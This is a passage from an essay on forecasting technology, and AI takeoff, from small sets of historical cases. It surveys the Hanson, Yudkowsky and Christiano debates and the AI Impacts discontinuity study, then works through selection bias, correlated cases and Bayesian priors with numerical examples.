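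Yudkowsky was most suspicious of trends that people extended past a change in their causes. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced that trend. He said he would be "downright indignant" if minds a million times faster took over the work and chips didn't improve faster. One commenter replied that engineers already needed more help from computers with each generation of chips just to keep the doubling time steady, because the remaining problems were harder. The commenter added that past attempts to forecast better than the trend line had gone badly.

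Hanson replied that people always compare things by picking out some features and ignoring others, so the question is which features suit the purpose. A mask and a hammer might match in colour and texture, which is relevant to choosing wall art but useless for working out how hard a hammer is to carry around. He had taken his own categories from the economics of growth and innovation, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades.

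In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky replies that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one category already assumes most of Hanson's conclusion. We can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it has killed other people, or from knowing what its poison does to nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky argues that people need the second, causal kind of reasoning to decide which events belong together, even if they then count outcomes.

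Hanson's forecast depends on a theory of what causes transitions between growth modes, and he offered that theory only as a possibility. He suggested that a new mode may require an economy of a certain size, or that a larger economy makes more attempts at finding one. Either idea would justify measuring the length of a mode in doublings of output. The regularity disappears when length is measured in years, because hunting lasted about two million years and farming about seven thousand. Growth economists had tested their concepts mainly within the industrial era, so their work gives less support to comparisons across eras.

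People also disagree about which events belong in the class. Commenters on *The Weak Inside View* proposed adding multicellular life, sexual reproduction, the first tools and writing. One defended Hanson's list, saying that he had used the best hard data on growth and that other turning points were hard to see in it. Another pointed out that some of those turning points happened before the data began. Holtz, commenting on a later model of this type, objected that human history contains just two such transitions, and that calling them "phase shifts" suggests a law nobody has established. Ege Erdil replied that nobody can assume the present growth rate will continue either, so any forecast needs some model.

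Yudkowsky was right that the grouping needs a causal theory, but his alternative is of little use for a timeline because it gives no dates. He acknowledged that his view could support a claim like "things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time should halve. He also could not think of a historical case in which such causal reasoning had contradicted a trend and been proved right.

Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. He also did not treat the dates as an AI timeline. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from some years later, he thought AI was probably at least a century away. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls Hanson's paper the main attempt he knows of to explore whether a still faster mode might come. The conclusion he quotes is conditional on taking growth modes seriously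 and expecting the next transition to resemble the old ones.

### Applying a rule to every case it fits

By 2021 Christiano had become Yudkowsky's main opponent on how suddenly AI would change the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano preferred to compare AI with developments he considered gradual, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions, chess programs, computers and ships. Yudkowsky preferred comparisons with nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, Bitcoin and the evolution of humans from apes. The essay calls such exchanges "reference class tennis" and parodies them with a player who expects AI to be slow because computers, like turtles, have hard cases.

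Hanson treated farming and industry as sudden changes, while Christiano treated them as gradual, because they were measuring different things. Hanson compared each new growth rate with the one before it. Christiano claimed that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within one year. AI Impacts tested a general form of Christiano's condition against history by checking whether each faster doubling had come after one that took at most four times as long. It found two apparent exceptions, one starting around 4000 BC.

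Yudkowsky tried to show that Christiano applied his preference for gradual change selectively. Apple could offer almost unlimited money, he said, yet Steve Jobs could not find a successor 90% as good as himself. Someone who believed that every leader has rivals only slightly behind should have expected such a successor to exist, since there are billions of people and they are built alike. Yudkowsky said he had made this mistake himself when he expected his writing to produce many people with abilities like his own. He argued that if gradualists excused the case of Jobs afterwards, they could then use the outcome to decide whether their rule applied.

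The facts of the example were uncertain. Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had searched hard for someone other than Tim Cook, and remarked that Apple's share price looked healthy. Yudkowsky was relying on his memory of a conversation. Carl Shulman, another participant, thought ordinary data already explained the gap, since Jobs was an extreme case from the tail of a distribution, and people who are exceptional in several ways at once are rarer still. He would use the same kind of data for technology companies, where it suggests that leaders are usually months to a few years ahead.

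Christiano compared like with like, expecting progress in a field to resemble past progress in that field, technologies to resemble earlier technologies, and elections to resemble earlier elections. He treated variation in people's talent as a separate matter. He added that batteries, solar panels and microscopes improve unremarkably year after year, so Yudkowsky must be using some similar baseline or he would be constantly surprised.

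This is a good answer about Jobs, but it doesn't settle which things are alike. Christiano thought future AI would resemble present AI. Yudkowsky grouped AGI with natural selection and the human mind, though he conceded that these cases were too few and too different for a proper outside view. Christiano gave a causal reason for setting the human example aside. Evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to do science or build machines, so a small change could suddenly make them much better at both. AI companies are trying to make their products useful, so they would be unlikely to pass up such an easy improvement. Yudkowsky agreed that this should make some difference, but did not think it showed that AI would become general gradually.

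Karnofsky tested the other side's consistency by objecting that start-ups' promises would deserve the same 5% as a sudden leap in AI. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who had backed many companies with grand plans for physical technologies. As far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to achieving its vision, although some had made money.

A forecaster who gives each of a hundred independent promises a 5% chance of coming true should expect about five to come true, and the chance that all hundred fail is only 0.6%. If all of them did fail, the forecaster should lower the estimate for promises of that kind. AI could still be an exception, but only for reasons that don't apply to most of the start-ups. Karnofsky thought he had such reasons for the claim that AI might take over the world, but not for the claim that it would arrive in a sudden jump.

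Yudkowsky and Karnofsky both asked their opponents to apply a rule to every case it covered, including those where it gave embarrassing results. Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, noticed that each side would make bad predictions using the other's approach, one about Jobs and the other about start-ups. A forecaster can't know whether a rule works without trying it on cases outside the argument.

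### Writing the class down first

A forecaster's choice of class is easier to check if it is fixed before the forecaster looks at the outcomes. For commercial fusion power, a forecaster might choose energy technologies whose physics worked in a laboratory before anyone could build a useful plant. The forecaster would write that rule down, list every technology that satisfies it, including those that never sold any power, and only then look up how long each one took, keeping any awkward cases. It helps to start from a list that somebody else compiled for another purpose.

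Hanson's class does not meet this standard. He told Yudkowsky that he had thought of the transitions as "sudden growth speedups", which describes their outcome. Such a class may indicate how large any future speed-up would be. But it cannot give the chance that a particular new technology will cause one, because it leaves out all the technologies that didn't, which by Hanson's own account include fire, writing and computers.

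The forecaster should also explain why members of the class ought to share the outcome. In the fusion example, the reason might be that engineers learn slowly because each trial requires a large plant that takes years to build. Someone who expects small, cheap reactors can then dispute that reason and suggest better comparisons. Christiano's argument about evolution was useful in the same way, because Yudkowsky could see exactly what he would have to dispute.

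More than one class is usually defensible, and the forecaster should then report the result for each. For the airliner, a forecaster might give weights of 50% to all technologies, 40% to vehicles and 10% to flying machines, based on how much they trust each figure. The combined chance of a big jump is then about 40%. Weights of 30%, 50% and 20% raise it to 49%. Both results treat the three-out-of-three record as a 100% chance, which is generous. A reader who sees only "40%" can't tell that a modest change in the weights moves the answer by nine points, or that the classes range from 24% to 100%.

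## How selection and shared causes distort a small set of cases

Writing down a rule before looking at the outcomes keeps a forecaster from adjusting it to fit them, but it doesn't help if the forecaster heard of the cases because of how they turned out. Histories of technology are mostly about machines that worked, especially the most dramatic ones. With only five cases, a single missing one can change the answer.

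### Picking cases because of how they turned out

In the 1970s and 1980s, many scholars studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico to explain why some poor countries had grown so fast. All five governments kept tight control over workers, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested this conclusion on slower-growing countries as well. She scored each country from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries but 7% across the developing world, where the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly.

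People may have chosen East Asia only because they knew it well, but it still misled them. Growth there was unusually high, so choosing the region had much the same effect as choosing countries for their high growth.

Someone who studies only sudden advances can make the same mistake about technology. Nuclear weapons and the ceramic superconductors of 1987 were both large jumps that came with major changes in basic science. Katja Grace noticed this in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* but doubted that it meant much. She estimated from a list of scientific advances that the twentieth century had about seventy of similar importance. One was penicillin, and her team had found no jump that it caused. Nobody has checked most of the others, but if only two of the seventy led to jumps, the link between major scientific advances and jumps would be much weaker than it looks from those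 two cases alone.

The date a record ends can also bias it. Geddes describes the economist Albert Hirschman's study of Chilean inflation, which ended in 1961 after two years in which prices rose only 5% and 10%. Hirschman suggested that countries eventually learn to control inflation, but Chile's later figures showed no sign of this. A forecaster who starts charting a technology because it has just had two spectacular years takes a similar risk.

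Geddes still thought that studying selected cases was useful for suggesting causes and working out how events unfolded, but she objected to testing an explanation on the same cases that had suggested it. Her rule is stricter than the one in process tracing, which allows researchers to test an explanation on the same case if they use new facts. The two rules are compatible, because researchers can use new facts about the atomic bomb to find out what caused that jump, but they need to study other technologies to learn how often the same cause produces one.

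### Technologies that people are still waiting for

Physicists have worked on fusion power since the mid-twentieth century, but no fusion plant sells electricity yet. A table of how long past technologies took to arrive will probably omit fusion because it has no arrival date. Statisticians call this a censored case, meaning that the technology had not arrived when the record was taken, so the forecaster knows only a minimum waiting time.

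Suppose a forecaster finds three technologies that arrived after 10, 20 and 30 years of work, and two that people have pursued for 60 and 70 years without success. The average wait for the three that arrived is 20 years. The forecaster can include the other two by assuming that every technology has the same chance of arriving in each year of work. Counting only the three successes gives three arrivals in 60 years of work, or 5% a year. Adding the 130 years spent on the other two gives three arrivals in 190 years, or about 1.6% a year. The chance that a similar technology arrives within its first 20 years then falls from 64% to 27%.

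A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, but dropping the unfinished cases would still make the forecast too early under any plausible alternative. Counting fusion as a permanent failure would make the forecast too late, because fusion researchers are still at work, whereas the curriculum teams that Fox remembered as never finishing had given up. The most difficult cases are technologies that people pursued, abandoned and forgot, because there is no record of how many years they worked on them.

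### Famous failures of prediction

Writers who warn against trusting experts on new technology repeatedly cite the same stories. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy in 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction almost immediately after. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before he oversaw the first one. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but he flew in 1903.

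Michael Aird examined these stories in *Failures in technology forecasting*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky, who had both used them. Fermi, when asked, said that by "remote possibility" he meant 10%, and events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The only evidence for Wright's prediction is his own recollection in 1908. Szilard was reacting to Rutherford's dismissal, so the timing was less of a coincidence than it sounds. Aird partly accepted a commenter's objection that this made technology look even less predictable, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his own remark would prompt the discovery.

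How people found the stories is a bigger problem than their details. Aird points out that someone looking for embarrassing forecasts could probably find four whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to one, so the stories barely help us decide between those two rates. If someone had drawn four forecasts at random and found all four wrong, the ratio would be about 96 million to one in favor of the 1% rate.

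Kokotajlo replied that even hand-picked cases can set a minimum for how often something happens, if they come from a small enough group. Suppose there have been a hundred important technological advances, and that nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both took almost the whole world by surprise. Then at least 2% of important advances were surprises, however many others the writer ignored. Kokotajlo thought both might belong in the top twenty, which would make the minimum 10% for that group. This is a good reply as long as whoever ranks the advances does not treat surprise as a sign of importance.

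### The AI Impacts study of sudden progress

The most detailed attempt to count sudden advances is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Grace and three colleagues last revised substantially in 2020. They began with about ninety suggested cases. AI Impacts (2019) reports that many came from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora or responses to a bounty, and that the researchers found others by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They then chose measures of progress for which they could find data, such as the height of the tallest building. About fifty of the suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished.

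They call a jump a discontinuity and measure its size by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. Suppose the best machine scores 600 units and scores have been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine scores 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress comes all at once, the jump is zero.

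The researchers call a jump substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point definitely departed from it. When the data are sparse or erratic, a point can be a century ahead of the best-fitting line without being very surprising.

The study covers 21 case studies and 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump and 15 had a large one. The 88 substantial jumps came from 63 events, because one event can affect several trends. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

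| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
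| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of carrying people and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
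| Ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Particle accelerators, chess programs and telecommunications bandwidth had no substantial jumps. Nuclear weapons had an enormous one in energy per unit of weight, but the researchers found no clear improvement in energy per dollar. Of the 88 jumps, 73 were in the 16 trends that measured a desirable feature other than a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. This suggests that progress may be smoother when many people work directly on the thing being measured, though Grace left that as a question for later research.

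The AI Impacts researchers deliberately looked where they expected jumps, so finding them in 20 of 38 trends does not show that about half of all technologies jump. AI Impacts calls its count a "loose upper bound" on the frequency in similar trends. The bound is loose because nobody knows how much this selection raised the count. It is also not quite a strict bound, since the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

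The study nevertheless made jumps look more common than the team had expected. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written when the team had verified only about five examples, described the base rate as "extremely low". Grace later explained that she had read too much into the difficulty of finding good examples. The team received better suggestions as the work went on, and found some jumps where it wasn't looking for them.

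### Trend lines and hindsight

The number of jumps also depends on which curve the researchers draw through the earlier data. They usually assumed progress was linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage each year. On that basis, the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven substantial jumps in tonnage and six in displacement between 1637 and 1876. Measured against a hyperbola, which gets steeper until it becomes vertical at a particular date, the same ships had no substantial jumps. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the same change of curve cuts the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

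The hyperbola fits the past well, but it implies that ships would become infinitely large in the late 1860s. By many measures, nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. A curve can therefore make old jumps disappear and still be useless for forecasting. The choice of curve can also make jumps appear. Land speed records show no substantial jumps if researchers fit one straight line to the whole history, but they show four jumps of 12 to 25 years if researchers fit several straight lines to different periods.

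People who look back on a trend also know how it continued. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of steamships. Atlantic crossings were getting faster, but before the first transatlantic flight it was unclear whether that progress was linear or exponential. Later voyages showed that it was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster who had assumed exponential progress would have expected a much shorter wait, and so would have been less wrong than the 500-year figure suggests.

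Hindsight can also make events look more predictable than they were. A historian can compare the American and German nuclear programmes of 1945, but probably nobody at the time knew the state of both. Shah thought people could have foreseen many of the jumps that depended on new physics, including nuclear weapons and spaceflight, but added that this might be hindsight bias.

The second transatlantic telegraph cable performed about as well as a good ordinary cable. Its 1,335-year jump looks astonishing on a graph because the first cable had worked very badly. Engineers in the 1860s would have been asking when somebody would pay for another attempt. To find out how surprising an event was, a forecaster should read what people wrote before it happened, though this is slower than fitting a line and often impossible for older technologies.

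### A survey of fifty technologies

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem in the informal review behind the 24% figure. He started from a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind, taking fifty histories of technologies from Wikipedia. For most of them he read little more than the Wikipedia article, then judged whether each history contained a jump. He thought nineteen did, thirteen might and eighteen probably didn't, and he rated twelve of the jumps as big. He warned that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many.

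Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve technologies he rated as big jumps would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust jump, which would be four of his fifty technologies, or 8%. A member of the AI Impacts team replied that Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates, while AI Impacts had started with strong candidates and found that 32% of the trends it examined had a large, robust jump. The team had investigated seven of Sempere's twelve and confirmed three. At that rate, about five of the twelve would pass, or 10% of the fifty. Sempere pointed out that seven cases were too few to settle the rate.

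The AI Impacts researcher also worried that some entries, such as robotics, cover so many technologies that we should almost expect a jump in at least one. Sempere divided his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each group.

The projects also defined jumps differently. AI Impacts excludes a technology's first appearance, because anything new, even a model of scooter, goes from zero to one, which would always count as infinitely many years of progress. Sempere counted the first aeroplanes and the invention of PCR, a method of copying DNA. Shah thought such first appearances had little bearing on AI. He also questioned the entry for petroleum, whose use had grown quickly after 1850, because he thought it more relevant whether people had suddenly become much better at heating their homes or travelling long distances. He accepted printing and nuclear weapons as jumps.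 The 24% therefore depends a good deal on Sempere's judgement of what counts as a jump.

Even at face value, the 24% is compatible with Shah's 5% estimate for a jump just when AI reaches human-level ability. If a field's history has five stages and a jump is equally likely in each, a 24% chance of a jump somewhere gives each stage a chance of just under 5%.

This arithmetic assumes that human-level ability is no more likely to bring a jump than any other stage, which Bensinger and Yudkowsky disputed. If a jump were three times as likely at that stage as at each of the others, the chance would be about 10%. Shah's other reason for a low figure was that many people had worked on AI for decades and had probably found most of the easy improvements.

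Sempere also estimated the average time before a technology's first big jump. He excluded printing, counted from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever was later, and got 88 years, which he converted into a chance of roughly 1% a year. But the average omits technologies that had not yet jumped, which are censored cases. Sempere allowed for this by applying the 1% only to technologies that will eventually jump. If a new technology has a 10% chance of being one of them, its yearly chance of a jump is about 0.1%.

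### Cases that share a cause

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of customs in many societies, and Francis Galton asked how many of the cases were independent. Neighbouring peoples may have borrowed a custom or inherited it from common ancestors. Two societies that share a custom for that reason provide little more evidence than one. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. To reduce it, George Murdock sorted about 1,200 peoples into some 200 groups of closely related cultures. He and Douglas White then built a sample of 186 cultures that were less closely related.

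Lists of technologies have the same problem. Sempere's twelve big jumps include nuclear weapons and radar, which both advanced quickly because governments paid for them during the Second World War. His entry for rockets cites the V-2, a German weapon from the same war, and spaceflight, also on the list, depends on rockets. He counts the switch from vacuum tubes to transistors as a jump in radio, but the transistor also has its own entry. In the AI Impacts table, four of the ten events are faster ways of sending something across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern*, which is also in the table, laid the second telegraph cable.

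A standard approximation shows how much this overlap matters:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between any two of them, which is 0 if the cases are independent and 1 if each one repeats the others. The formula comes from the variance of an average (the square of its typical error). With independent cases, that variance is the variance of a single case divided by n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ because the errors cancel less. The effective number is the number of independent cases whose average would have the same variance.

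Five cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent cases. Adding more equally correlated cases hardly helps, because the effective number stays below two. Even a weak correlation matters in a long list. If Sempere's fifty technologies were independent, his 24% would have a typical chance error of about six percentage points. With a correlation of 0.1, they would count as about eight and a half independent cases, and the error would be about 15 points.

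Forecasters also can't simply multiply likelihood ratios from related cases. In the earlier example with two hypotheses, one jump favoured the higher rate by 5 to 1, and two independent jumps would favour it by 25 to 1. If the same war produced both jumps, and would have produced either both or neither, the second adds no evidence and the ratio stays at 5 to 1. The predictive interval, the range in which the next case should fall with a stated probability, must also be wider when the cases overlap.

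Nobody can measure ρ reliably from five cases, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the cases' history and try several values. If ρ is 0.2, five cases count as about 2.8 independent ones. The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated, which is often false. Suppose three of the five cases came from the same wartime programme and have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, while the other two are unrelated to any other case. The three wartime cases then count as about 1.2, and the whole set as about 3.2.

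How independent the cases are also depends on the forecaster's question. Radar and the atomic bomb are poor independent evidence of how often technologies in general jump, because wartime funding accelerated both. A forecaster who wants to know what happens when a government suddenly spends vast sums on a technology should keep both, since they were different technical problems that received the same treatment, but would also need to include the wartime programmes that spent heavily and produced nothing.

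## How far a handful of cases should move a probability

Suppose a forecaster has avoided these distortions and has five fairly chosen, independent cases, and that none of the five technologies made a large jump in performance. What is the chance that a sixth will?

If none of five past technologies jumped, counting alone puts the probability of a jump at 0%, which can't be right. Even if one technology in four jumps, all five in a sample will be smooth about 24% of the time. To get a sensible estimate, the forecaster has to combine the count with a prior for the long-run rate of jumps.

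### None out of five

A uniform prior treats every rate of jumps from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. If the rate is p, the chance that five technologies are all smooth is (1 − p)⁵, and the chance that five are smooth and the sixth jumps is p(1 − p)⁵. Averaged over all values of p, these come to 1/6 and 1/42. Dividing the second by the first gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14%, of a jump after five smooth cases.

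Another common choice is the Jeffreys prior, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. It puts the chance at about 8%. A third forecaster might already have a prior worth twenty earlier cases with an average rate of 5%, much like Shah's imagined list of twenty technologies with one jump. That forecaster gets 4%. One formula covers all three:

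chance of a jump = (m × prior average + jumps seen) ÷ (m + cases seen)

Here m is the number of cases that would carry as much weight as the prior. It is two for the uniform prior and one for the Jeffreys prior, and both priors have a mean of 50%.

| Prior | Before any cases | After 0 jumps in 5 | After 1 jump in 5 | After 12 jumps in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (worth 2 cases) | 50% | 14% | 29% | 25% |
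| Jeffreys (worth 1 case) | 50% | 8% | 25% | 25% |
| Average of 5%, worth 20 cases | 5% | 4% | 8% | 19% |

With five cases, the estimate depends largely on the prior. If all five are smooth, the highest of the three estimates is three and a half times the lowest. With fifty cases, twelve of them jumps, as in Sempere's list, the three estimates lie between 19% and 25%.

The uniform and Jeffreys priors are meant to express ignorance, but both start by giving a jump even odds, which hardly anyone who knows the history of technology would do. The American drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), notes that statisticians have no universally preferred way to represent a lack of information. When data are scarce, a supposedly neutral prior can also strongly affect the result by giving weight to values that people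 know are unlikely.

Five smooth cases still help rule out high rates of jumps. They are about 25 times as probable if the rate is 5% as if it is 50%. But they are only 3.3 times as probable at 5% as at 25%, and most of the disagreement about technology is in that lower range. A forecaster who began with even odds on 5% and 25% would lower their estimate of the chance of a jump from 15% to just under 10%.

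The third forecaster's twenty cases must not include any of the five and must be about as relevant as the five. If the twenty are miscellaneous and the five are close comparisons, the prior should count as fewer than twenty cases.

### Predicting a fifth waiting time from four

Forecasting a timeline requires waiting times as well as frequencies. For example, four hypothetical technologies might arrive after 10, 20, 40 and 80 years of work. Waiting times are lopsided, so a forecaster might assume they follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 years to 20 is as big as the step from 40 to 80.

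The natural logarithms of the four times are 2.30, 3.00, 3.69 and 4.38. Their average is 3.34, which converts back to a median of about 28 years. Their sample standard deviation, which divides by three rather than four, is 0.89.

If these two estimates were exact, the 80% range for the logarithm would be 3.34 ± 1.28 × 0.89, because the middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the average. This converts to between 9 and 89 years.

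That interval is too narrow. Four cases give only a rough idea of the median, and the next technology will differ from the median as well. Allowing for both means multiplying the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/4), which widens the interval to between 8 and 102 years. The spread is also uncertain, since four cases can easily be closer together than technologies in general. To allow for this, statisticians replace the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. With four cases it has three degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.28 to 1.64:

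average of the logarithms ± 1.64 × 0.89 × √(1 + 1/4)

The 80% predictive interval is now about 5.5 to 146 years. If a forecaster repeatedly drew four cases from a lognormal distribution and used the simpler method, the "80%" intervals would contain the next case only about 67% of the time. The two methods differ more at the extremes. The chance that the next technology takes over 500 years is less than 0.1% under the simpler method and about 3% under the fuller calculation.

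Four cases are too few to test the assumption that waiting times are lognormal. A rougher method avoids that assumption and treats the next technology as equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the five waiting times. It then has a one-in-five chance of being the slowest and a one-in-five chance of being the fastest, which leaves a 60% chance that it falls between 10 and 80 years. The lognormal calculation gives 62% for the same range. The rougher method can't show how far outside that range the next case might fall.

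Both methods assume that the cases are exchangeable. The FDA explains this with a test: if someone saw the outcomes without their labels, the values should not help them guess which outcome belongs to which label. A forecaster could imagine seeing the four waiting times without the technologies' names. If it would be easy to guess that the 80-year wait belonged to the technology that needed enormous power plants, the cases aren't exchangeable. A forecaster who knows that the new technology also needs enormous plants shouldn't treat all four cases as equally good guides.

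### A fifth case, and fifty years of failure

Suppose the forecaster finds a fifth technology that took 30 years. The median barely changes, from 28.3 to 28.6 years, but the 80% interval narrows to about 8 to 105 years. The interval narrows because the new case is close to the median, which lowers the estimated spread, and because the extra case reduces the multiplier from 1.64 to 1.53.

More evidence can also make the forecast less certain. If the fifth technology had taken 300 years, the median would have risen to 45 years and the interval would have widened to 5–409 years. The first four cases gave the forecaster little reason to expect such a long wait.

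Now go back to the original four cases and suppose that people have already worked on the new technology for 50 years without success. The forecaster has to remove the part of the distribution in which it would have arrived by now and rescale the rest. At the start, there was about a 30.4% chance of a wait longer than 50 years and a 21.6% chance of one longer than 70. The chance of success in the next twenty years is therefore

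(30.4% − 21.6%) ÷ 30.4% ≈ 29%

When work began, the chance of success within the first twenty years was 38%. After fifty years of failure, the chance for the next twenty is lower, because the technology now looks like one of the slow ones. The chance that it will have arrived reaches 50% only after about another 47 years.

This figure is also sensitive to small changes. Treating the median and spread as exact gives a 41% chance of success in the next twenty years. Including the fifth case of 30 years gives about 36%, because it makes very long waits look less likely. A constant yearly chance of arrival gives about 33%, based on four arrivals in 200 years of work, including the 50 failed ones. (A forecaster with no completed cases needs another method, such as the rule Davidson developed for AGI.)

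### Why knowing the old cases perfectly is not enough

The forecast was very wide even though the four waiting times were exact, because most of the width comes from differences between technologies. Researching the 40-year technology in more detail would narrow the forecast only if it revealed why that technology took twice as long as another. Even if a forecaster had a thousand cases with the same median and spread, the 80% interval would still run from 9 to 89 years.

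Medical statisticians face the same problem when they plan a trial and want to use results from earlier ones. They often know a lot about each earlier trial, because it had hundreds of patients, but they have only a few trials. Adding all the earlier patients' data to the new trial's data would assume that the trials differed only by chance.

*Summarizing historical information on controls in clinical trials* (Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues, 2010) describes an alternative that statisticians call a meta-analytic-predictive prior. Each trial's result varies around its own true value because the number of patients is limited. The true values also vary around an overall average because hospitals, patients and other treatments differ between trials. The method estimates both kinds of variation from the old trials, predicts the true value in the next trial, and uses that prediction as the prior.

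The old patients turn out to be worth surprisingly little. In one example, 930 patients from eleven trials gave a prior worth about 90 patients in the new trial, and the trials differed only slightly. In another, four trials differed more, and their 363 patients were worth about 20. There is a limit that no number of patients can exceed:

maximum worth in patients = variance between patients ÷ variance between trials

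Suppose about a quarter of patients improve on a placebo. The variance between patients is then 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the true rate typically differs from trial to trial by 5 percentage points, the variance between trials is 0.0025 and the old trials can never be worth more than 75 patients. If it differs by 10 points, the limit is about 19 patients.

Borrowing can still be valuable. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of secukinumab, a drug for a form of arthritis that affects the spine. The company had data from eight earlier trials, in which more than 500 patients took a placebo. The share who improved ranged from about 12% to 37% across the trials. The company used these results to form a prior that averaged 26% and counted as much as data from 43 patients. This let it give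 the drug to 24 patients and a placebo to only six. Fifteen of the 24 patients on the drug improved, compared with one of the six on placebo, and the trial met its criterion for success.

### Borrowing from a single case

The two-level method works even with one earlier study, but a single study reveals nothing about how much studies differ. That number has to come from somewhere else. Röver and Friede (2026), in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, derive a simple formula:

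variance of the prediction = (error of the old study)² + 2 × variance between studies

The between-study variance appears twice because both the old study and the new one can differ from the overall average.

Röver and Friede give the example of Topcat, a trial of the drug spironolactone in 3,445 people with heart failure. Its hazard ratio was 0.89, meaning that hospital admissions and deaths from heart disease happened among treated patients at 89% of the rate in the placebo group. The standard error was small, at 0.077 on a logarithmic scale. Röver and Friede assumed a moderate amount of variation between studies, which accounted for about 95% of the variance in their prediction for a new trial. The 95% interval for the new hazard ratio ran from 0.41 to 1.95, which includes both a large benefit and serious harm. In predicting the new trial's result, data from Topcat's 3,445 patients counted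 only as much as data from 399. Even if Topcat had measured its own effect perfectly, the standard deviation of the prediction would have fallen only from 0.362 to 0.354.

The assumed variation between studies matters more when there is less data to check it against. In their other example, 70 patients with a rare kidney disease had a hazard ratio of 0.53. Under the original assumption about variation, the 95% range for a new study ran from 5.6 times lower than that ratio to 5.6 times higher. Halving the assumed variation reduced the factor to 3.1, and doubling it raised the factor to 24. The shape of the assumed distribution made little difference except in the tails. Weber and colleagues also consider the assumption about variation crucial when there are fewer than five trials.

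The same formula applies to a forecaster who has one historical waiting time, say 40 years. Nobody doubts the date, so the first term is zero and the width of the forecast depends entirely on the assumed spread between technologies. If the logarithms of the waiting times have a standard deviation of 0.9, as in the four invented cases, the 80% interval is about 8 to 204 years. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it is about 16 to 99 years.

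A forecaster could take the median waiting time from the close comparisons and estimate the spread from a much larger collection of less similar technologies. This requires waiting times in the two groups to vary by about the same factor, which is a weaker assumption than expecting the groups to have the same median. The less similar technologies will probably vary more, though.

### Allowing for the chance that history is irrelevant

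The calculations so far assume that the new case belongs with the old ones. To allow for the possibility that it doesn't, statisticians mix the prior based on history with a vague one:

robust prior = (1 − w) × historical prior + w × vague prior

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the probability that the old evidence is irrelevant, and they use Bayes' theorem to update it as new results come in.

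In the earlier example, the forecaster's twenty older cases suggested a 5% chance of a jump. Suppose the new technology is a kind of software and the older ones were mostly machines, so the forecaster gives a 20% chance that the old record is irrelevant. If it is irrelevant, the forecaster would use a uniform prior, which *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes as a vague prior for yes-or-no outcomes. The forecaster then looks at five other software technologies.

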